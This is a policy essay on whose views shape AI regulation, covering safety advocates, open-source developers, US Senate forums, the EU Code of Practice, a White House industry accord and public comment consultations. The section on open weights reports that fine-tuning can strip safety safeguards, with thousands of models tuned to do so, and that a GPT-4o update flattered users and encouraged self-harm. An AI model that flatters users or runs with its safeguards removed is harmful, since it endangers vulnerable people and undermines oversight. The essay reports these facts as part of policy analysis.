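# Who is heard in AI policy: safety advocates, open-source developers and citizens' assemblies

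## Who are safety advocates and open-source developers, and what do they disagree about?

AI policy consists of the laws, standards and official guidance that governments use to try to influence how artificial intelligence is made and used. The officials who write it seldom build AI themselves, so they consult people who do, along with academics, campaigners and occasionally ordinary citizens. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They observed that governments tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI, and who often have a direct interest in the rules.

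Safety advocates and open-source developers also want a say in AI policy. Safety advocates press for rules to prevent severe or large-scale harm from advanced AI. Open-source developers publish software or AI models under licences that let others use, change and share them. The two groups often have no conflict, but they disagree about powerful AI models that anyone can download. Many safety rules only work if someone keeps control of a model after its release, and publishing a model means giving up that control.

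### Safety advocates

Safety advocates worry about very large harms, such as an engineered pandemic, an attack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that humans can no longer control. They differ widely on what should be done about these risks.

CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a research nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, is one of the more moderate safety groups. It wants to keep the United States ahead in AI while guarding against national-security threats, and its priorities include American chip manufacturing. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded at fifteen, works largely on legislation. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and sponsored the state's later AI safety law. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) backs licensing, audits and liability for AI companies. It also supports a pause on frontier experiments (work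 on the most capable current models) and a moratorium of at least fifteen years on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human experts at general tasks.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, the problem of making a smarter-than-human system act in line with human values. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the creation of such systems, but changed course within about three years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI staff, is a little less strict. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep the safe applications they already have. Both MIRI and the CAIS Action Fund would count as "the safety side" in a list of participants, but a legislator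 who has met only the CAIS Action Fund has not heard MIRI's case.

Civil-rights groups and trade unions also want AI regulated, but usually for other reasons: discrimination, surveillance, jobs and pay. Some of them have been closer to the developers' position on open models. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI models that anyone can download. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the digital-rights group Access Now urged the agency to consider corporate power and marginalised communities, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out that open models may allow more independent testing and more competition. Public Knowledge, a consumer and internet-rights group, praised the agency for recommending that models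 stay open.

Safety advocates do overlap with other campaigners, however. Members of an Encode chapter told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that they had lobbied a North Carolina town council for a police-surveillance bill drafted by the American Civil Liberties Union. Encode also helped lead a coalition of 77 groups, many of them concerned with children, against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (Common Sense Media, 2025). In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Revanur described allies with "very different terminal goals", including bereaved mothers and actors who fear voice cloning. An actor can join such a coalition without taking a view on pandemics or superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to count all its members as safety advocates.

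### Open-source developers

Open source began as a way of licensing software. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) describes its core as reliable permission for downstream users (people who run or build on a published program) to use, study, modify and redistribute the program without asking again. The original author generally cannot take that permission back.

Open-source developers have little in common beyond the licence. Volunteers and small teams maintain many versions of the Linux operating system, often with no user accounts and no central record of who runs their code. EleutherAI is a nonprofit research institute that works on open AI models. Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, also campaigns for openness. Hugging Face and GitHub are companies that host other people's work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, counted more than 200,000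 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Firms with large budgets and their own commercial strategies, such as Meta, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, train expensive models and release them for download.

These differences matter when someone drafts a rule. A reporting duty that Meta's lawyers could handle as routine might end a project that three people run in their evenings. A Meta lobbyist who speaks for "open source" may well be right about the technology but know little about the people who run such small projects.

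### Open weights, fine-tuning and why release is final

An AI language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model produces good answers. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's knowledge.

Releasing a model's weights does not make it fully open source. To rebuild the model from scratch, or check why it behaves as it does, outsiders also need the training code and data, which most developers don't release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that people loosely call most published frontier models "open source" when only the weights are available. However, the ATOM Project, which promotes American open models, lists the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2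 as fully open.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of new examples, which changes the model's weights. It costs a fraction of what the original training did. A clinic can use it to adapt a model to medical notes, or a university to teach one a language that large companies neglect. But a model's training to refuse dangerous requests is also stored in the weights, so fine-tuning can remove it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat the safeguards of any model, so developers can at most make this more laborious. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. Separate filters that screen questions and answers offer even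 less protection, since whoever runs the model can leave them off.

However, the biggest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

Casper and colleagues use two cases to show why a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies people already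 had. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

### The dispute over control

Safety advocates worry about what happens after a model's weights are released. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a response to questions from the NTIA, argues that a company serving a model over the internet can watch for misuse and respond, but nobody can do this for a copy on a stranger's machine. It also argues that nobody can be confident about what a model is capable of, because new prompting methods and fine-tuning keep revealing abilities that the first tests missed. If the weights are already public, those discoveries come too late. MIRI therefore wants developers to release weights only when they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm.

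In 2024, MIRI thought that existing systems probably did not pose catastrophic risks, but it wanted to set a precedent for later ones. The argument is stronger now. Casper and colleagues note that makers of closed models have begun to report that their systems are approaching critical risk thresholds, and cite estimates that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind.

Open-source developers focus on who would have to comply with AI rules. Slater complains that lawmakers tend to picture one company that builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what customers do with it. For a developer without that control, a duty to monitor users amounts to an order to stop publishing. Slater wants obligations to follow "an actor's actual knowledge and control", and does not ask for an exemption. He draws on the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that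 safety depends on more than the model, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. EleutherAI told the NTIA that openness gives control to the people closest to the setting where a model is used, and that restrictions on open weights would have large downsides and comparatively little benefit.

Little of this disagreement is about facts. Slater values open source partly because no author can revoke the permission it grants, and that same irreversibility alarms MIRI. Even the companies and organisations behind a July 2026 open letter in favour of open weights conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, as Xinhua reported in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

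Much of the disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. MIRI asks the developer to show that a release is safe. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked the NTIA to base policy on marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add beyond what closed ones already make possible. Under that standard, the government has to show that a restriction is worthwhile. The two standards might often lead to the same decision if tests for dangerous capabilities were good, but current tests are not good enough for that, so the side with the burden of proof will tend to lose.

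A safety advocate can accept Slater's principle about control and still ask for serious testing before release, because a developer has complete control over a model until it is published and none afterwards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes roughly this approach. Özcan and colleagues explain that it recognises how hard monitoring is after an open release and steers developers towards safeguards beforehand. Tse and colleagues would make the test before an open release stricter than the one before a closed release, because nothing can catch a mistake afterwards. They would apply their framework only to models near the frontier, so it would not cover the volunteer with a Linux project. That narrows the dispute a good deal, though a developer of large open models might still reply that a stricter test for open releases gives closed competitors an advantage.

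Safety advocates disagree about which risks open release increases. MIRI worries that careless owners of a downloaded model could lose control of it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

### What the two groups share

The two groups overlap, since a person can publish open-weight models and also want binding tests for the most dangerous ones. Tse and colleagues include staff of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and of Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. The paper by Casper and colleagues has authors from the Center for AI Safety and from Hugging Face. Many safety researchers need open weights for their experiments, because they cannot look inside a model that they can use only through a company's website. MIRI acknowledged in 2024 that open weights help such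 research, and counted this in favour of opening the models of that time.

Both groups distrust concentrated power. The Future of Life Institute opposes near-monopolies by giant AI corporations and surveillance by governments, and Revanur worries about a president who controls superintelligence while Congress and the courts are still catching up. Open-source developers see publishing weights as a remedy because it lets people work without permission from a handful of firms. It may be a weaker remedy than they hope, since Tech Policy Press' *NTIA's Balanced Approach* warns that concentration elsewhere in the development and deployment of AI could cancel out the competition that open weights create. The problem for safety advocates is that strict rules can suit the companies most able to afford them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI, told the NTIA to be wary of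 warnings about open models from AI companies that want protection from competitors.

Both groups also say the public should have a part in the decision. The Future of Life Institute would keep its moratorium in place until after a process of "global deliberation and consent", and the Linux Foundation's *Collective Wisdom* says everyone has a right to a voice in the conversation about AI's future.

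### Presence, voice and influence

Taking part in AI policy can mean having presence, voice or influence. Presence is being in the room. Voice is being able to make a case there, and it takes speaking time and usually some technical and legal skill, which Slater thinks open-source projects are short of. Influence is changing the result. Encode's staff were present when the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law in 2026, but their standing near him doesn't show whether Encode changed what the law said. Influence doesn't require presence, since a company that skips every hearing may still get its way if legislators fear that it will leave the state.

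People reach officials through several channels. Officials invite some people to forums and advisory bodies, and lobbyists approach lawmakers directly. Anyone may answer a request for comment, a public notice asking for written views, but Aaronson and Moreno observe that few people do, and that those who do tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lottery study a question and make recommendations, and advocates appear as witnesses without a vote.

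A common scale for what officials offer the public is the Spectrum of Public Participation, from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Spectrum Evolution* dates its launch to 1998. In the version by IAP2 (2018), each step pairs an aim with a promise.

| Step | What officials set out to do | What they promise the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give balanced, objective information about the problem and the options | To keep people informed |
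| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input affected the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so that officials understand and consider their concerns | To reflect those concerns directly in the options, and report back |
| Collaborate | Share each part of the decision, including the choice of a preferred solution | To follow people's advice as far as possible |
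| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | To carry out what the public decides |

To "consult" people, officials must not only accept comments but also explain what effect they had. Aaronson and Moreno found no such feedback in any of the three countries they studied.

Bankhead (2026) reports in *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* that a working group has proposed to stop treating "inform", the bottom step, as a level of participation, arguing that one-way communication gives people no influence over a decision. IAP2 had yet to approve the change when she wrote.

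The scale ranks exercises by what officials promise, which can differ from what they deliver. Officials might rewrite a clause because of a single comment in a "consult" exercise, while a long "collaborate" exercise might lead only to a report that nobody reads. The scale doesn't cover private lobbying.

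## Who is invited when officials choose the participants?

Officials who want expert advice often simply choose whom to invite, and that choice determines which objections are raised while a text can still change. The table compares three attempts to settle AI policy among chosen participants: the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

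| | Insight Forums (2023) | EU Code of Practice (2024–2025) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants | The senators who hosted them | The EU's AI Office, from people who applied | The White House hosted; a chief executive circulated the draft |
| Who took part | 165 guests over nine sessions | About 1,000 participants, with extra workshops for model providers | Technology executives and government officials |
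| Public record | Guest lists and written statements, no transcripts | Successive drafts and the final text | The one-page text, no record of the negotiation |
| What followed | A policy roadmap but no comprehensive law | A voluntary code tied to binding EU law | Voluntary promises, with dates added later |

### The Senate's Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced the forums in June 2023. He thought ordinary committee hearings, in which senators take turns questioning witnesses, would not work for a subject as complex as AI. He wanted experts to argue with one another while "senators and our staffs and others just listen", as VentureBeat quoted him. He and three colleagues, one Democrat and two Republicans, hosted nine closed sessions between September and December.

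Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, put the number of guests at 165. That figure counts a few people twice. Former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alex Karp of the defence-software company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association were on the guest lists for both the first and last sessions.

The first session damaged the series' reputation. Of the 22 people on VentureBeat's list, 14 ran, had run or had co-founded companies, or led trade associations. The list also included the president of the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), the head of a large civil-rights coalition and the AI researcher Deborah Raji, so Lazzaro was wrong to write that the guests were all powerful tech executives. Later sessions were more mixed. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 108 guests at the first six forums, including 44 from industry, nearly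 40 from civil society and 14 from universities.

Open-source organisations were fairly well represented. Hugging Face had a guest at two sessions, and EleutherAI, the Mozilla Foundation and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had one each. Only two guests came from organisations that were clearly safety advocates: Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, at the session on innovation, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, at the session on risk. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, had expected others to describe open models as a threat to national security. He told Miller he was surprised by how little division there was.

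### The forum on risk, guest by guest

The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios", so it should have been the safety advocates' best chance to speak. Miller lists seventeen participants, and the table groups them by employer.

| Category | Participants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop), Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific), Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics) | 5 |
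| Investor | Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Andrew Ng (AI Fund) | 2 |
| Academic | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Huey-Meei Chang (Georgetown), Renée Cummings (Virginia), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Alexander Titus (Southern California) | 5 |
| Safety advocate | Malo Bourgon (MIRI) | 1 |
| Rights or public-interest group | Okezue Bell (Fidutam), Janet Haven (Data & Society) | 2 |
| Trade union | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO Technology Institute) | 1 |
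| Industry-friendly think tank | Hodan Omaar (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) | 1 |
| Open-source representative | None | 0 |

Sorting the participants by employer makes the safety side look weaker than it was. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter that March asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mądry led OpenAI's work on preparing for severe risks. He and Kaplan could speak about those risks with inside knowledge, but their employers would also have to follow any rules.

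Nobody at the session represented open-source developers. The closest was probably Casado, whose firm later defended open models to the NTIA, but a venture capitalist has different concerns from someone who maintains a free program. It is hard to say how much their absence hurt them. Miller does not list open models among the session's topics. There may have been no attack on them to answer, or the subject may not have come up because nobody in the room worked on it.

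The session lasted two hours, or about seven minutes per guest if no senator spoke. Schumer opened by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", meaning the chances that AI more capable than humans would end in disaster or go well. Bourgon gave a figure in double digits. Russell refused to treat the question as a forecast, since people will decide what happens. He later told Miller that several guests had said zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest. Russell was a party to the argument, and there is no transcript to check his account against.

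The guests also discussed whether companies such as OpenAI stoke fear of AI to get rules that keep competitors out. Attendees said the group quickly dismissed this theory. Defenders of open models often make this complaint, and someone from EleutherAI or Hugging Face might have pressed it harder.

Apart from the four hosts, two senators came to at least part of the session, while more than 65 had come to the first forum to hear Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the other executives. Staff filled the room, and they do much of the work of drafting laws, so the small turnout of senators matters less than it seems. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, includes written statements from fifteen of the guests, but none from Ballantyne or Chang.

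### The national-security forum and the roadmap

The ninth forum, held the same day, was about national security. Two of its 21 guests came from civil-society groups (the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice) and one from a union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers. Most of the others came from technology firms, defence contractors, investors and defence think tanks, or had retired from the military. Neither safety advocates nor open-source developers had a representative.

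The choice of guests seems to have affected what was discussed. Miller reports that most of the technology firms asked for more government money, and that guests said little about whether the government should spend more on military AI. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, objected to making "big bets" with billions of taxpayers' money. The two civil-society groups warned in writing that national-security agencies were escaping the safeguards applied to the rest of government.

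In May 2024 the four hosts published the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, a list of ideas for Senate committees to consider that drew partly on the forums. Schumer had promised legislation within months, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law as a result.

The roadmap's most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research. Industry guests had asked for research money at the forum on innovation, but the figure came from a national commission, chaired by Schmidt, that had reported in 2021, two years before the forums began. Any influence Schmidt had on the figure therefore didn't depend on a seat at the forums.

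### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Code of Practice sets out how these companies can meet those duties. They can decline to sign it, but must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, ran the drafting. It invited applications from companies, academics, civil-society groups and copyright holders, and about a thousand participants joined. They worked in four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, severe-risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Most participants could only comment on drafts, while thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the AI Office wrote them.

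Bengio, who had been one of seventeen participants in the Senate, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was a vice-chair for governance. None of the thirteen came from an open-source organisation, though one of them, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, had co-written research on the marginal risk of open models. Open-source organisations therefore had to persuade a group of writers that included people close to the safety advocates' concerns.

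Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access, while civil-society groups had far less chance to talk to the chairs. The Commission had justified the workshops by saying that the Code applied mainly to providers, and had promised to share minutes with the other participants. That is a reasonable argument for consulting providers closely on whether a measure is workable, but a weaker one for letting them discuss how strict it should be without their critics present.

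The changes between drafts did not consistently favour one side. The first two drafts, from late 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that makers of the most capable models had to assess. In the third, from March 2025, the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies need only consider. This was a loss for rights groups but not for safety advocates, because loss of control over AI stayed on the compulsory list, together with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The shorter list suited companies, which would have less to assess, but it also fits the outlook of drafters who specialise in catastrophic risk, so it isn't good evidence that the workshops decided the matter.

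Safety advocates also got outside evaluation of the most capable models into the final text of July 2025. But a provider can skip the evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

Open-source developers gained some concessions in addition to the AI Act's exemption for many open-source models. A company must protect its model's weights from theft only until it publishes them, and it does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download. Developers of frontier open-weight models must still assess and reduce severe risks before release.

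OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. The chance to attend special workshops therefore did not guarantee that a provider would sign.

### The White House Accord

In Washington in September 2026, Meta reportedly wrote the first draft of President Trump's AI industry pledge. Gold (2026), in *Exclusive: How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Meta's chief, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump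 for lunch on 29 September. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. All of this comes from unnamed sources, but Gold and Politico separately reported much the same account.

Zuckerberg had already objected to a proposed national AI regulator in August, when Trump phoned him, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan.

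*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Musk, whose xAI had become part of SpaceX. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

*Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes four layers of control in the one-page accord. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have a board committee review the results. The deal, which Trump called "morally binding", had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines.

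Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

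No safety organisation or open-source project was among the signatories or the reported drafters. The director of national intelligence leads the task force that oversees the accord, and the members Stan names are all government officials.

Some of the executives share views with the absent groups. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and Amodei described the accord as only "a start". Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models. But Amodei was agreeing to rules for his own company, and Zuckerberg had no obvious reason to raise the problems of volunteer projects.

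Safety advocates might still recognise some of their ideas in the accord, which includes the audits that the Future of Life Institute wanted but not the licensing or liability. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, so safety advocates may get another chance to argue for penalties. Open-source developers have less to object to for now, because only six large companies made promises and none of the four layers requires anyone to withhold a model's weights. That could change if Congress turned the accord into a law for all developers without considering who else it would cover.

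### Should expert meetings be closed?

Supporters of closed meetings usually argue that they encourage candour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they aren't confined to public talking points. Mike Capps, the head of an AI company, told Lazzaro that the senators at the Senate's seventh forum were well informed and asked strong questions, and that nobody was performing for television. About eighty staff members were taking notes.

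A closed meeting should also let politicians admit what they don't know. The first forum lost this advantage because senators could not ask questions. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* argued that prepared remarks by chief executives do little for lawmakers who need to ask questions without fear of looking uninformed. Meeting in private also did not make every guest candid, if Russell was right that their estimates of the danger followed their financial interests.

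Speed and technical knowledge are better arguments. The accord took about a week from the dinner to the signing, while the EU needed more than nine months for its Code. People who train frontier models know things about them that outsiders don't, and some of that knowledge, such as how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, shouldn't be public. But the accord was quick partly because it settled little. The EU's drafters spent much of their time on questions the White House left open, such as when a company may go without an outside evaluator.

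The main objection is that nobody outside can hold the participants to what they said, which Venkatasubramanian also acknowledged. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that assesses governments' AI policies, had written to Schumer that June to object to earlier private briefings. It argued that if senators had learned of risks from AI, they should put them on the public record.

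In closed meetings, also, only the people present can correct mistakes and one-sided claims. At the Senate's fourth forum, the head of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, got a notable amount of speaking time and described how his software had helped Ukraine and caught child abusers. A labour leader replied that employers and police also use such tools to watch workers and unmask protesters. Without a union in the room, the senators might have heard only about the benefits. Dominique Harrison, a racial-equity consultant at the same session, said she ran out of time to answer the banks' optimistic account of AI in lending.

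Officials could answer much of this objection while keeping the meetings closed. They could publish the guest list beforehand, release written statements and a summary of the disagreements afterwards, and let people who weren't there respond before anything is final. The Senate did part of this, and the EU published whole drafts for comment. The White House published the accord only after the companies had signed it, which was too late for objections to be useful.

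Opening the meetings to the public would not have changed who was invited, though. If the Senate's forum on risk had been televised, open-source developers could have watched it, but they still would have had no representative among the participants.

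## Who answers open calls for comment, and do the answers change policy?

Anyone can answer a request for comment without an invitation. US federal agencies announce these requests in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Open-source developers were missing from the Senate's forum on risk, but less than three months later any of them could write to the NTIA about open-weight models on the same terms as Meta. How officials must handle a comment depends on whether they are making a binding rule.

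### What agencies owe the people who comment

Congress tends to pass broad laws and leave agencies to work out the details. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite "data, views, or arguments" from the public, and consider the comments before issuing the final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts also expect agencies to respond to significant comments. An agency can disagree with a comment, but if it ignores a serious objection, opponents of the rule can ask a court to overturn it.

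A request for information, also called a request for comment, asks for facts or opinions without proposing a rule. The agency may use the replies in a report or strategy, or not use them, and the Act does not require it to respond to them. The US consultations on open-weight models in 2024 and on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 were both requests of this kind. The NTIA, which ran the first, rarely makes binding rules. Spangher and colleagues collected federal rulemaking documents from 2016 to 2026 and found two proposed rules from the NTIA and 5,548 from the Environmental Protection Agency.

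### The NTIA's question about open weights

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, told the NTIA to consult the public. Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, announced the request for comment at a few Washington think tanks, and people had from 20 February to 27 March 2024 to reply. The notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. According to Aaronson and Moreno, most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused by how many there were.

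The agency received 326 comments, 241 of them from individuals. Eighty-one of these gave no name, though some mentioned an occupation, such as "artist" or "systems engineer". The anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI.

A quarter of the comments, 81 in all, were anonymous, so it is hard to know how much weight they deserve. An engineer whose employer sells closed models has a good reason to withhold her name, but so does someone who wants to comment more than once. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the respondents were insiders with a stake in the argument over open and closed models. That is plausible because the agency did little to reach anyone else, but nobody can fully check it without knowing who wrote the anonymous comments.

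The table compares the NTIA's consultation with the two others that Aaronson and Moreno studied, using the counts in their tables.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open-weight models | Discussion paper on responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Time to comment | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine weeks in 2023 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Individuals | 241 | 161 | 1 |
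| Firms | 30 | 106 | 18 |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 25 | 66 | 42 |
| Non-profit groups | 17 | 65 | 3 |
| Trade associations | 9 | 30 | Not counted separately |
| Government bodies | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Other | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| **Total** | **326** | **447** | **73** |

The Colombian column isn't quite comparable with the others because the ministry's form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor who wrote on her own behalf would probably appear under universities. Even so, the consultation seems to have reached few people outside universities and offices. The ministry mentioned it on social media only five days before it closed, and did not attach the draft. One respondent complained of trouble finding the document.

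Australia received another 63 submissions in confidence. Its officials also held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables with 549 participants in total, so more people may have joined these events than made written submissions. The government did not publish the participants' names. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may have raised interest. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare.

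### Did the three governments respond?

Aaronson and Moreno placed the consultations on the IAP2 scale, to which they added two steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive". All three governments acknowledged the comments, but Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none had changed its policy in response, so none counted as responsive.

Colombia is Aaronson and Moreno's clearest case, because it published a draft that anyone can compare with the final roadmap. The ministry finished the roadmap six days after comments closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions, and it wrote in the roadmap that public feedback had improved the text. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content, and did not identify any change that came from a comment.

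The verdict seems harsh on Australia. In January 2024 its government published an interim response that summarised what people had said and set out its plans. Many submissions had asked for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to design guardrails for AI and promised to consider a permanent one. It also replied to particular submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual. A temporary group is a modest result, and the government may have wanted one anyway. Still, the response was much closer to the feedback that IAP2 expects of officials who "consult" people than anything the other two governments offered.

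In the United States, Davidson said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that the NTIA had "listened to concerns" raised in the consultation, which was open for another six days. The agency's report to the White House that July mentioned the consultation, but Aaronson and Moreno found no explanation in it of how the comments had affected the conclusions.

The NTIA's conclusions did suit many of the commenters. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, and to keep collecting evidence about their risks. EleutherAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the anonymous enthusiasts had all argued for a similar policy. MIRI had wanted stricter conditions, but the advice to keep collecting evidence partly addressed its concerns.

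So the NTIA may have been more responsive than it looked. But it had not published a draft recommendation, so there is no earlier position to compare with the final one. The comments may have persuaded its staff, or the staff may have leaned towards openness from the start and received many comments that agreed with them. Aaronson and Moreno are right that the agency should have explained itself, but they have less basis for saying that the comments didn't change its policy.

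### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments in February, and in April the government published 10,068 of them. The number received must have been higher, because NITRD, the federal computing research coordination office that helped run the consultation, had already removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

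The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort through the submissions. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313 of them, about 93%, to individuals. Around 95% of these individuals wrote about AI and copyright, and many were worried about artists. IFP describes over 90% of the individual submissions as extremely short, negative and non-substantive.

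"Non-substantive" is a matter of judgement, however. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) also used a language model to discard comments from the same collection that lacked meaningful policy input, but removed only 485, including "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" By IFP's standard, more than 8,000 comments were non-substantive. If an illustrator writes two angry lines about companies training on her drawings without permission, officials can easily work out what she wants, even though she hasn't drafted a policy.

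IFP focused on 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations. Of these, 1,129 were about infrastructure such as data centres and power lines, 605 were about evidence of AI's risks, and 156 were about open-source AI. Some recommendations fell under several topics. They included ideas shared by safety advocates and ideas shared by open-source developers. The recommendations on risk included standard tests, outside auditors and incident reporting. Those on open source included public money and computing power for open models, evaluation of the models' dangers, and guidance on responsible release. IFP notes that developers of frontier models tended to avoid discussing evidence about risks.

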